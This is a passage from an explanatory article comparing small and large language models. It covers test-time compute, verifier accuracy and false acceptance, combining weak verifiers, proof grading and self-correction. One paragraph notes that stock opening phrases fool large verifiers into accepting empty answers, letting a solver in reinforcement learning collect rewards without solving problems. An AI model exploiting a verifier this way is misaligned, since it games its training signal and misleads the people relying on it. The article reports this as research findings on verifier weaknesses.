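Some features of the comparison favoured the smaller model. Only the smaller model had extra test-time compute. Snell and colleagues also assumed that both models trained on the same amount of data. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model 14 times as large is probably undertrained on that data, and one that split the same training compute better between parameters and tokens would have been harder to beat. The compute count also leaves out the 2,048 samples per problem taken to measure difficulty, which the system used to choose its method.

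### A 1B model against a 405B model

Liu and colleagues took the idea much further in 2025, giving Llama-3.2-1B a process verifier and a budget of 512 samples per problem. It scored 72.2% on MATH-500, while Llama-3.1-405B scored 71.4% with one chain of thought. On AIME24, the 1B model scored 10.0% and the 405B model scored 23.3%.

The win was a difference of four problems out of 500, which is well within random variation, and the loss was a difference of four out of 30. If all the answers were equally long, generating 512 of them with the 1-billion-parameter model would take about 25% more computation than generating one with the larger model. A verifier then has to read them. Liu and colleagues tested verifiers with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, so even the smallest was larger than the model whose answers it checked. With the smallest verifier included, the small system would use about three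 times the larger model's computation.

Their result for Llama-3.2-3B is more convincing. The 3-billion-parameter model beat the 405-billion-parameter model on both tests, by 75.6% to 71.4% and by 30.0% to 23.3%. Snell and colleagues had matched their models' compute in advance, whereas Liu and colleagues calculated it afterwards. By their count, the smaller model used 28% less computation to answer the questions, and less than a hundredth as much once pretraining is included.

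They also claim that the distilled 7-billion-parameter model beats R1, its teacher, on both tests when it has extra test-time compute. Their figures support this only for AIME24, where it scored 83.3% against 79.8%, a difference of about one problem. On MATH-500, R1 scored higher, at 97.3% against 95.2%.

#### What happens when every size gets the same help

Comparing models by size is fairer when the larger ones also get extra test-time compute. Liu and colleagues tested ten models this way on MATH-500, and six of them appear here.

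| Model | One answer | Majority vote | Guided by a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.0 | 39.0 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.4 | 58.4 | 78.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8 | 66.4 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 31.6 | 47.2 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.8 | 83.6 | 91.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 |

The smallest models gained the most. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model led the 0.5-billion one by 52 points when each gave one answer, but by only 15 with a verifier. Its lead over the 7-billion-parameter model shrank from 7.0 points to 0.8. Even with the extra compute, only one of the ten models, Qwen2.5-32B, finished behind smaller models in its family, trailing the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions by 0.4 points. The gaps also shrink partly because the best models solve most of MATH-500, which leaves few problems on which they could pull ahead.

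Most of the improvement in the smallest models came from the verifier. Voting alone raised the 1-billion-parameter model from 26% to 39%, still far below the 405-billion-parameter model's 71%, and the verifier added another 27 points. The verifier can also be by far the largest part of the system. Qwen2.5-7B scored 91.0% with a 72-billion-parameter verifier and 88.0% with a 7-billion-parameter one, so the "7B" result in the table comes from a system with about 79 billion parameters.

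The choice of verifier also matters. When Llama-3.1-8B searched with verifiers trained on other models' solutions, two families of verifiers gave worse results than a plain majority vote. Even the good verifiers helped much less on harder problems. Qwen2.5-7B reached only 36.7% on AIME24 with the 72-billion-parameter verifier, while the distilled model of the same size scored 63.3% with no verifier. On hard problems, then, better training made up for small size much more than extra samples did.

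### Reasoning training against size on logic puzzles

Helff and colleagues turned their train puzzles into a benchmark with 20 levels of difficulty. A model's score is the sum of the shares of puzzles it solves at each level, so a perfect score is 20. They gave conventional and reasoning models one attempt at each puzzle.

| Model | Score out of 20 | Easy puzzles | Medium puzzles | Cost of the test |
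|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 3.8 | 7% | 0% | $0.14 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 5.6 | 22% | 1% | $0.82 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 8.8 | 67% | 8% | $5.33 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 7.3 | 47% | 5% | $576.40 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.0 | 82% | 41% | $11.54 |
| GPT-5 | 15.4 | 90% | 72% | $103.13 |

The three Llama models allow the clearest comparison because their sizes are public. Moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised the score by 1.8. Distilling R1's reasoning into a 70-billion-parameter Llama model raised it by another 3.2 with no increase in size. The distilled model generated about 24 times as many tokens, so the gain comes from training and test-time compute together.

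Every reasoning model in the study beat every conventional one, including GPT-4.5, by far the most expensive model to run. Helff and colleagues conclude that adding parameters brings limited gains in logical reasoning. GPT-5 mini beat GPT-4.5 at a much lower price, but OpenAI hasn't published either model's size, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-5 mini is smaller, or by how much.

Comparing effort settings within a single product avoids some of this uncertainty. GPT-5 mini scored 9.7 at low effort, 12.0 at its default setting and 14.2 at high effort, where it used 11 times as many tokens as at low effort. Its high-effort score nearly matched GPT-5's at about a quarter of the cost, which could be a reason for buyers to try the cheaper model first. High effort helped OpenAI's o4-mini less. Its overall score rose only from 12.3 to 12.8, and its accuracy on medium puzzles fell from 52%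 to 40%.

#### An 8B model trained on the benchmark

Helff and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on about 18,000 of their own puzzles, ordered from easiest to hardest. They trained it on the correct rules, without reinforcement learning. Its score rose from 3.8 to 8.7, well above the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's 5.6 and almost equal to the 70-billion-parameter reasoning model's 8.8.

None of the training rules appeared in the test, so the model didn't simply memorize answers. But unlike the 70-billion-parameter models, it had been trained on thousands of puzzles of the same kind. Giving one of the larger models the same training would show how much of the gap is due to that training.

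Some of the skill carried over to other tests. Accuracy rose from 10.3% to 42.3% on similar puzzles about houses instead of trains, and from 42.6% to 59.7% on MMLU's high-school statistics questions. It rose less elsewhere, by 6.6 points on CLUTRR (reasoning about family relationships), 2.8 on MMLU as a whole, and 0.9 and 5.2 on two versions of LogiQA (ordinary logic questions).

### A tiny model that solves puzzles

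Specialisation can go much further than this. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only two layers and 7 million parameters. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, both sets of puzzles in which the solver works out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. Both scores beat those of several large models of the time, including R1, which has almost 100,000 times as many parameters.

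The network makes up for its size by running many times on the same puzzle. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it keeps a current answer and a set of working notes, both stored as numbers. It updates the notes several times, using the puzzle, the current answer and the existing notes, and then uses the notes to update the answer. It can repeat this cycle up to 16 times, correcting earlier mistakes as it goes. This is a form of test-time compute, although the network writes no chain of thought.

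*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) attributes its model's strong results to using the small network together with heavy data augmentation (extra training puzzles made by altering existing ones), feedback at many stages of the computation, and several answers combined at test time. The comparison with R1 is therefore between a system built and trained for this kind of puzzle and a general model that had to work from a prompt.

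A win of this kind is very weak evidence of general ability. The network takes in a puzzle and puts out a solution. It can't read a question in English or explain what it did, and it needs separate training for each type of puzzle. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that a version with 5 million parameters scored 87.4% on a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles. The predecessor of these networks learned from only about a thousand examples, with no pretraining. That is impressive for Sudoku, where the rules never change and every puzzle has the same format. But these networks lack nearly everything that a language model stores in its parameters, such as facts, vocabulary and the ability to recognise what kind of problem it is facing.

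### Where extra compute stops helping

Longer reasoning can help only if a model uses it well. *StyleBench* tested 15 open models with 270 million to 120 billion parameters on five tests, using five prompts that each asked for a different style of reasoning. On the two hardest tests, AIME and Game of 24, smaller models generally failed before they ran out of tokens. They didn't consistently use more tokens than larger models, and they often stopped at an answer that looked plausible but broke the rules of the problem. Raising the token limit would not help a model that stops early. Prompts to search through several options improved results on these two tests only for models above 15 billion parameters.

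The study's CommonsenseQA results are less useful as evidence about small models. Models of up to 15 billion parameters averaged barely 6% even with the best style, which the researchers attributed to a lack of capacity. But each question has five options, so random guessing would score about 20%. The much lower score suggests that many answers were in a format the scoring program couldn't read. The researchers report that small models often ignored instructions about answer format, which may also have lowered their scores on the other tests.

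#### A misreported gain for an 8B model

*TextReasoningBench* appears to show that small models gain almost nothing from longer reasoning. Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026) tested language models on five text-classification tasks, such as sorting news by topic and spotting sarcasm. They report that long reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy by only 0.3%, from 80.44 to 80.70, but added more than five points for two much larger models. They conclude that long reasoning becomes effective only at large scale.

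The 80.44, however, is the model's average with a majority vote over several chains of thought. When it answered directly, which is the baseline they used for the larger models, Qwen3-8B averaged 66.4. Measured the same way for every model, their results point in the other direction:

| Model | Direct answer | Long reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 66.4 | 80.7 | +14.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 80.1 | 85.6 | +5.5 |
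| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.6 | 84.0 | +5.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.7 | 90.1 | +1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.5 | 84.1 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 84.0 | 83.2 | −0.9 |

With long reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which are many times its size, did when answering directly. When those models also reasoned, they led by three to five points.

Most of Qwen3-8B's improvement came from two tasks, detecting irony and detecting sarcasm. Its direct answers on sarcasm, a two-option task, were right only 32% of the time, so it must have been strongly biased towards one option. Correcting that bias is useful, but it isn't multi-step reasoning. On the other three tasks, the gain averaged about four points, still more than Kimi-K2 or DeepSeek-V3.2 gained on them. The comparison included only one small model, so it can't establish how the benefit of long reasoning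 changes with size, but it does remove the study's main evidence that small models can't benefit.

#### Recent open models

Among recent open models with published sizes, smaller models tend to match larger ones on some tests and trail them on others. This was true of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and V4-Pro before post-training, and of GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B in Lin and Huang's comparison. A developer who wants to replace a large model with a small one therefore has to test both on the intended task, with the same amount of test-time compute.

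## Whether larger models are better at checking others' solutions

The smallest models' gains from extra test-time compute came mostly from the verifier that picked out their correct answers. Larger models are usually more accurate verifiers, meaning that they judge a larger share of solutions correctly. But the more accurate of two verifiers can be less useful, and the benefit of size also depends on how hard the problem is and which model wrote the solution.

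### How a verifier reaches a verdict

A verifier is given a problem and a proposed solution, without the official answer, and accepts or rejects the solution. Early verifiers were models trained specifically for this task, such as the one in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced GSM8K. Many systems now ask an ordinary language model for a judgement. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) told their models to act as a teacher marking a student's answer, consider whether the facts and reasoning were sound, and finish with "correct" or "incorrect". The model writes a chain of thought before its verdict and often solves the problem itself along the way.

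The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct solutions that a verifier accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. A good verifier has a high TPR and a low FPR. To turn these rates into a measure of usefulness, Lu and colleagues imagine a system that keeps sampling solutions until the verifier accepts one. If the solver is right with probability a, the accuracy of the accepted solutions is

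precision = a × TPR / (a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR)

Verifier gain is this precision minus a, the accuracy the solver has without a verifier.

Suppose a solver produces 1,000 solutions, of which 80% are correct. Verifier A accepts 85% of the correct solutions and 30% of the wrong ones, while verifier B accepts 98% and 60%.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted, out of 800 | 680 | 784 |
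| Wrong solutions accepted, out of 200 | 60 | 120 |
| Share of all verdicts that are right | 82.0% | 86.4% |
| Share of accepted solutions that are correct | 91.9% | 86.7% |
| Verifier gain | 11.9 points | 6.7 points |

Verifier B is more accurate but helps less. Because 80% of the solutions are correct, a verifier that tends to accept solutions gets most verdicts right without detecting many errors. A verifier that accepted every solution would be 80% accurate but provide no gain.

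When a verifier accepts a solution, the odds that the solution is correct are multiplied by TPR / FPR. The solver's odds are 4 to 1, which verifier A raises to about 11 to 1 and verifier B to only 6.5 to 1. Halving the FPR doubles the odds, whereas raising verifier B's TPR from 98% to 100% would barely change them. Verifier A rejects 120 correct solutions, but this matters little if the solver can try again. The solver needs about 1.35 attempts per accepted solution with verifier A, compared with 1.11 with verifier B.

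The gain from a verifier also depends on how accurate the solver is. Verifier A adds 24 points to a solver that is right half the time, but only 3 points to one that is right 95% of the time, because the second solver leaves few errors to remove.

Real verifiers can differ as much as these two. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, reports a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. In another test, AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score solutions, accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. With a solver that is right 80% of the time, those rates would make the first verifier 80% accurate with a gain of 11 points, and the second 68% accurate with a gain of 19. These figures don't show which model is the better verifier, because the two tests used different solutions, and the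 second used artificially corrupted ones whose errors may have been easier to spot.

### Accuracy and false acceptance across 37 models

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and R1-Distill families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their main results on size come from the 21 models with post-training. The nine datasets cover mathematics, school and university subjects, everyday knowledge, Sudoku, matrix multiplication and a logic problem called 3SAT. The models checked their own solutions, those of other models in their family, and those of models in other families.

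Larger verifiers judged more solutions correctly and wrongly rejected fewer. Their false positive rates did not consistently fall, and often rose with size, for example when R1-Distill models checked solutions from other models in their family. So a larger model can become more accurate by accepting more solutions, both correct and incorrect.

The results were similar when the researchers ranked verifiers by how well they solved the problems themselves. Better solvers accepted more wrong solutions from their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Gains were smallest when models checked their own work and largest when they checked work from other families. The researchers also tested whether the formula predicts real improvements by having 12 models check one another's solutions and letting each solver try up to ten times. The predicted gains tracked the real ones, more closely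 with ten attempts than with three.

#### Similarity between solver and verifier

The proposed cause is that a model tends to accept reasoning that resembles its own. If two models learned from similar text in similar ways, they may make the same mistake, and the verifier will then miss it. To measure resemblance, Lu and colleagues used a separate network to turn each solution into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the two models' solutions to the same problems. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong solutions from solvers that resembled them more, and their gains were lower. A second measure, based on how probable the verifier found the solver's text, gave the same result across families.

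These correlations don't establish the cause. Models that write long chains of thought probably resemble one another on such measures, and they also tend to be the strongest solvers, whose errors may be harder for any verifier to find. Some of the families counted as different are also related, since DeepSeek built all four R1-Distill models in this study on Qwen models.

Solver accuracy also complicates the comparison of gains. A Qwen3 model has little to improve when it checks its own family, whose solvers are among the most accurate in the study, but many of the solvers in other families are weaker. Verifier A's gain fell from 24 points to 3 solely because of solver accuracy, so some of the cross-family advantage probably reflects weaker solvers rather than better verification. A cleaner test would give the same wrong solutions to two equally capable verifiers, one from the solver's family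 and one from outside it.

Post-training had much the same effects as increasing model size. It made Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models more likely to accept their own wrong solutions and reduced their gains from self-checking, but it made them better at checking solutions from other model families. Someone choosing a verifier for a strong reasoning model therefore has some reason to prefer a capable model from another developer over a larger version of the same model.

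#### Kinds of task

Verifiers brought larger gains on mathematics, logic problems and Sudoku than on factual questions. A finished Sudoku grid is easy to check because the only test is whether any row, column or box repeats a number. Checking an answer about chemistry takes much the same knowledge as giving it. A small verifier stores fewer facts, so it is at a greater disadvantage on such questions.

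#### Empty answers that fool large models

A model's size also does not reliably stop it from accepting answers that contain no solution. *Checking the Checkers* reports that single symbols and stock phrases that typically open a chain of thought produced average false positive rates of 80.6% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B. The rates were 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1, whose sizes are undisclosed. This weakness matters most in reinforcement learning, where a solver that finds such a phrase can get rewards without solving the problem.

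### Easier problems and better-hidden errors

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the *Nature* study, examined how the problem and the solver affect a verifier. They tested GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Every model served as both solver and verifier. Each model attempted every problem 64 times, and the researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of all 15 models. They gave the verifiers eight attempts from each solver, half of them correct where possible.

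As problems got easier, verifiers in every model family accepted a steadily larger share of correct solutions (the true positive rate, or TPR), while their rejection of wrong solutions followed no clear trend. This is probably because verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so when their own answer is wrong, they reject a correct solution. The researchers used another model to look for such mistakes in GPT-4o's checks. On hard problems, it found them in 39.1% of the cases where GPT-4o had rejected a correct solution, which leaves most of the wrong rejections unexplained.

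The solver's strength mainly affected whether verifiers caught its errors. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those written by Qwen3-32B. For a solver with 80% accuracy, a verifier that accepted every correct solution would raise accuracy by less than 3 points if it also accepted 83% of the wrong ones, compared with nearly 13 points if it accepted 32%.

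Weak solvers more often contradict themselves, get simple arithmetic wrong or fail to give an answer, and a verifier can spot such errors without understanding the whole problem. A strong solver may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, leaving no obvious error. Zhou and colleagues had a model check wrong solutions for obvious errors and found that these were less common in solutions from stronger solvers. They compared only problems that every solver sometimes got wrong, so the trend isn't merely due to strong solvers failing on harder problems.

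Nearly all the verifiers, across model families, were worse at detecting errors from stronger solvers. This suggests that solver strength makes errors harder to detect even when the solver and verifier are not especially alike. It could also explain some of what Lu and colleagues attribute to similarity. Two Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before giving a verdict showed the same decline with stronger solvers, but unlike the models without long reasoning, they rejected more wrong solutions as problems got easier.

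### When a stronger verifier helps

Averaged over all problems, models that solved more problems were also better verifiers, and the relationship was nearly linear. Zhou and colleagues found that this relationship varied with problem difficulty. They scored verifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong solutions rejected. A verifier that accepts everything scores 50% on this measure, so a tendency to accept solutions no longer helps.

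On problems of medium difficulty, which the models solved 40–50% of the time on average, verifiers helped in proportion to their ability (correlation above 0.9). A verifier that solves the problem itself and accepts matching answers would produce roughly this result, because it would accept correct solutions about as often as it solves the problem.

On easy problems, with average success rates of 80–90%, verification improved in proportion to the verifier's ability until it could solve about 90% of these problems itself. Above that threshold, small improvements in ability brought large improvements in checking. The exact threshold is uncertain because there were only 15 verifiers.

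On hard problems, with average success rates of 10–30%, a stronger verifier added little or nothing. In mathematics, balanced accuracy improved at first and then levelled off at around 65%. In the other subjects it stayed flat, and on reasoning in ordinary language it fell below 50%, which is worse than guessing.

A verifier can do worse than chance on a multiple-choice question. Suppose the question has three options and the verifier always picks one of the two wrong ones. It then rejects every correct solution. When the solver is also wrong, the two pick the same option about half the time, so the verifier accepts about half of the wrong solutions and rejects the rest. Its balanced accuracy is the average of 0% and 50%, or about 25%.

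#### Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B

A good verifier can close most of the gap between a smaller solver and a larger one. When GPT-4o filtered their solutions, the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B, two of Google's open models, shrank from 10.3 points to 2.5. The smaller model gained more because it made more errors and its errors were easier for GPT-4o to detect.

This result comes from 181 mathematics problems in a narrow band of difficulty, with average success rates between 70% and 80%. Across whole subjects, the gap between weak and strong solvers shrank by 30–50% for most pairs. The verifier was also much stronger than Gemma2-9B, so the small model relied on a stronger one to catch up.

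Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers. Qwen2.5-7B came close to GPT-4o on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and whenever the solver was strong. But in these cases both verifiers added at most about 10 points, and often less. Using the smaller verifier in these cases can save money, though using no verifier might save more.

### Combining weak verifiers

Combining several verifiers may work when no single one is good enough. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a system that combines up to 33 open models, each with at most 72 billion parameters. Some are ordinary language models acting as judges, and others are reward models, which are trained to score answers.

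The simplest way to combine verifiers is to average their scores, but this gives a poor verifier as much influence as a good one. Weighting the verifiers by quality selected the right answer up to 11.2 points more often than plain averaging. Calculating good weights normally takes a large set of solutions already marked right or wrong, which users rarely have.

Weaver estimates each verifier's quality mostly from how often the verifiers agree. It first converts every score to a vote to accept or reject, and drops verifiers that seem uninformative. It then assumes that verifiers make their mistakes independently of one another. If a share a of all solutions is correct, the chance that verifiers 1 and 2 both accept a solution is

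P(both accept) = a × TPR₁ × TPR₂ + (1 − a) × FPR₁ × FPR₂

The votes give the left side of this equation, and a sample of about 1% of the questions with known answers gives an estimate of a. Each pair of verifiers adds another equation, and so does each verifier's overall acceptance rate. With three verifiers there are already six equations for the six unknown rates. Weaver finds the rates that best fit all the equations, then uses them to calculate the probability that each solution is correct.

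Verifiers A and B show why this works better than a plain average of their votes. When both accept a solution, it has a 95% chance of being correct. The chance is 58% when only B accepts and 36% when only A accepts, but an average treats both cases as a tie. B's rejections deserve more weight than its approvals because it rarely rejects a correct solution.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver on 100 answers that Llama 3.3 70B gave to each question. The scores below are averages over MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and two tests based on MMLU.

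| Method | Answers per question | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| First answer from Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 68.4% |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 100 | 69.1% |
| Majority vote | 100 | 72.2% |
| Top-ranked single reward model | 100 | 72.7% |
| Weaver | 100 | 87.7% |
| A perfect verifier | 100 | 91.9% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini | 1 | 86.7% |

Weaver recovered most of the correct answers that Llama had produced but a majority vote would have missed. This brought Llama, a conventional model, level with o3-mini, a reasoning model, although Weaver chose from 100 answers per question and o3-mini gave only one.

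Weaver still did better with larger models. With an 8-billion-parameter solver and verifiers no larger than that, it averaged 70.0%, compared with 57.2% for a majority vote. With a 70-billion-parameter solver and verifiers of up to 72 billion, it averaged 87.6%, compared with 71.6% for a majority vote. The larger setup's lead grew from 14.4 points with majority voting to 17.6 with Weaver. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, where solvers of different sizes shared the same verifiers, the lead usually shrank. Weaver's larger setup had both a larger solver and larger verifiers, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

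Verifiers trained on similar data make similar mistakes, which violates the assumption that their errors are independent. The researchers found that each added verifier helped less than the one before, and they suggest shared biases on hard questions as the reason. Running all the verifiers also takes a lot of computation, so the researchers trained a verifier with about 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the total computation per question by about 97%. A very small model can therefore be a good verifier for one kind of task after it learns from larger verifiers' scores.

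### Grading whole proofs

In all these studies, a solution counts as correct if its final answer is correct. Proofs need stricter checks because the statement to be proved is given from the start and every step has to follow logically. Two 2026 studies tested language models on proofs at the level of mathematical olympiads, which are competitions for the strongest school students.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models judged proofs that language models had written and human experts had graded. Four were open models (GPT-OSS-20B and 120B, and two Qwen3.5 models with 35 and 122 billion parameters), and two were commercial (GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to 87.7% for Gemini. The open models were also less consistent. The most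 consistent of them gave the same verdict in all three runs about 7.6 percentage points less often than the least consistent commercial model.

Nearly all of the difference in accuracy came from false acceptance. The open models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 points more often than the commercial ones, but the rates at which the two groups rejected correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. In some cases the verifier repeated a proof's faulty step and labeled it valid. In others it identified a missing argument, supplied one itself and then passed the proof.

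Prompts targeting specific kinds of error helped considerably. One asked the model to repair the proof and to reject it if the repairs were substantial, so the model's tendency to fill gaps helped it detect them. Together, 12 such prompts led GPT-OSS-120B to identify 137 of 140 known errors. GPT-OSS-20B flagged just as many flawed proofs with the same prompts, although it didn't always identify the known error. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen model flagged only 90.

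Prompts that catch nearly every error also reject many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues therefore built a more balanced system that checks each proof 12 times, using both general and specialised prompts, and accepts it if at least eight checks pass it. On one dataset, this raised the 35-billion-parameter model's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, higher than that of the commercial models. They conclude that frontier models are not essential for checking proofs. But only the open models were tested with the 12-check system, so the comparison shows that a smaller model with more test-time compute can match a commercial model without it. It is unknown whether the commercial models would regain their lead if they used the same system.

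#### Partial credit and planted errors

Checking looks much harder in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), where models grade proofs from 0 to 7. Experts planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 solutions with known flaws. The study measures how well the models' grades agree with human grades on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and larger disagreements are penalized more.

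Two experts reached 0.76. No model in the main comparison reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best model reached 0.53 without them. Verifiers ordinarily have neither, so 0.53 is closer to what a user should expect. The 48 solutions are too few to rank similar models reliably. An error planted in an otherwise expert proof may also be unusually hard to spot, as Zhou and colleagues found for strong solvers' errors.

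A reference solution didn't help every model. Some smaller ones, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-5 mini, agreed more closely with experts without one, because they often couldn't follow the solution they were given.

Ospanov and colleagues also fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models on artificial examples of flawed proofs. When given a reference solution and marking scheme, the 9-billion-parameter model improved from 0.02 to 0.35, almost equal to the 0.36 that the 27-billion-parameter model scored before training. The same training raised the larger model to 0.47. Without the reference solution and marking scheme, both models stayed below 0.1 even after training. They had apparently learned to apply a marking scheme, which is easier than judging an unfamiliar proof.

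#### One-sided verification

Accepting a wrong result is especially harmful in a system that builds long proofs, because the system may use hundreds of accepted intermediate results, or lemmas, to prove others, and errors compound. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) therefore proposes a one-sided verifier, which rejects as many wrong solutions as possible while rejecting only a small, limited share of correct ones.

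*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a way to build a verifier. The system splits a long solution into pieces, looks for errors in each piece, and then has a separate validator check every error it reports. Mistakes are easier to find in small pieces, and the validator keeps false alarms from ruling out correct work. Developers can add both steps to an existing verifier without making the model larger.

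### Formal proof checkers

For some mathematics, a program can replace a language model as the verifier. Proof assistants such as Lean, Coq and Isabelle have formal languages in which every step of a proof must follow fixed rules, and a small core program, the kernel, checks each step. Unless the kernel has a bug, it accepts no invalid proof, so its false positive rate is zero and a larger language model could not improve on it.

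Size then matters mainly for the solver, which has to find a proof and write it in the formal language. A small model can narrow the gap with a larger one by trying many times, since one valid proof is enough and the checker will accept it. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 8B can match the 70-billion-parameter version on MATH-500 and on MiniF2F, a collection of formal mathematics problems, when a perfect verifier selects its answers.

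But most proofs are written in ordinary language and must be translated into a formal one before a proof assistant can check them. Naik and colleagues point out that automatic translation still struggles with the variety and ambiguity of such proofs. A translation can also change the claim. If the original theorem concerns all positive integers and the formal version covers only the even ones, the proof assistant may correctly accept a proof of the wrong theorem. A person or a language model still has to judge whether the two statements match.

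## Whether larger models catch and correct their own errors

When Lu and colleagues paired solvers with verifiers, models that checked their own solutions gained the least. Checking is also only one part of self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without outside information about whether it is right. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) splits the process into detecting that a solution is wrong, locating the first wrong step and repairing the solution. A model might correctly reject a total that is far too large, then identify a correct step as the error and produce another wrong total. It can also repair an answer without locating the error, by solving the problem again from the start.

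Some of this checking happens during the chain of thought, before the model has given an answer. The rest happens in a second pass, when a user or a program asks the model to review an answer it has already given. A second pass can do harm, because the model may change a correct answer. If a is the accuracy of the first answers, r is the share of wrong answers that the second pass repairs and b is the share of correct answers that it breaks, then

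final accuracy = a × (1 − b) + (1 − a) × r

A model's repair rate is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects on review, and its break rate is the share of its correct answers that it makes wrong. If its initial accuracy is a, review raises accuracy only if the repair rate divided by the break rate is greater than a / (1 − a), a threshold that rises with accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time gains if its repair rate is more than 1.5 times its break rate. At 95% accuracy, the repair rate has to be more than 19 times the break rate.

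### Second passes before reasoning models

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked each of four models of the time for an answer, a review of that answer, and a new answer based on the review. They then repeated the last two steps once.

| Model | GSM8K, first answer | GSM8K, after two reviews | CommonsenseQA, first answer | CommonsenseQA, after two reviews |
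|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.0 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 36.5 |

Accuracy fell in every case. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When it changed its answer, it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one more often than the reverse.

Earlier studies had reported large gains, but they used the official answers to decide when a model should stop revising, so the model could never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Under this rule, Huang and colleagues also saw GPT-3.5 improve on CommonsenseQA, from 75.8% to 89.7%. Random guessing would produce most of that gain. Each question has five options, so a model that replaced its wrong answer with another option at random, never repeating one, would find the right one within two tries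 half the time, which would raise its accuracy to 87.9%.

The reviews also use computation that could go to other methods. One round of review takes three calls to the model, and it lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K by 0.8 points. With an earlier version of GPT-3.5, generating three answers and taking the majority vote raised accuracy from 76.7% to 82.5%.

These results are weak evidence about size. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo kept their first answers more often than the other two models, but OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of its three models. All the models except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per test, so GPT-4-Turbo's loss on GSM8K was three questions. The results also depended on the wording of the prompt. Llama-2's GSM8K score fell 18.5 points after one round of review with the default prompt, but only 4 points when the prompt asked the model to verify its answer and explain why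 the answer was or wasn't correct.

None of the four models was a reasoning model. Huang and colleagues asked why a model that could correct itself wouldn't simply give the right answer the first time. Reasoning models come close to this because they make many of their corrections before they answer. The 2023 results therefore don't show that current models can't correct themselves, though asking them to review their answers may still add little.

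### The conflict over size

Two later studies seem to disagree about whether self-checking improves as models grow. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Mind the Gap* that self-checking becomes more useful with more pretraining compute. They tested base models, which have had no post-training, from several generations of the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question in GSM8K and MATH, then judged each answer, and the researchers kept those it rated highly. They define the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers, which is much the same measure as verifier gain.

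They also calculate a relative gap, which compares the improvement on each question with the room left for it:

relative gap = (accuracy after filtering − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

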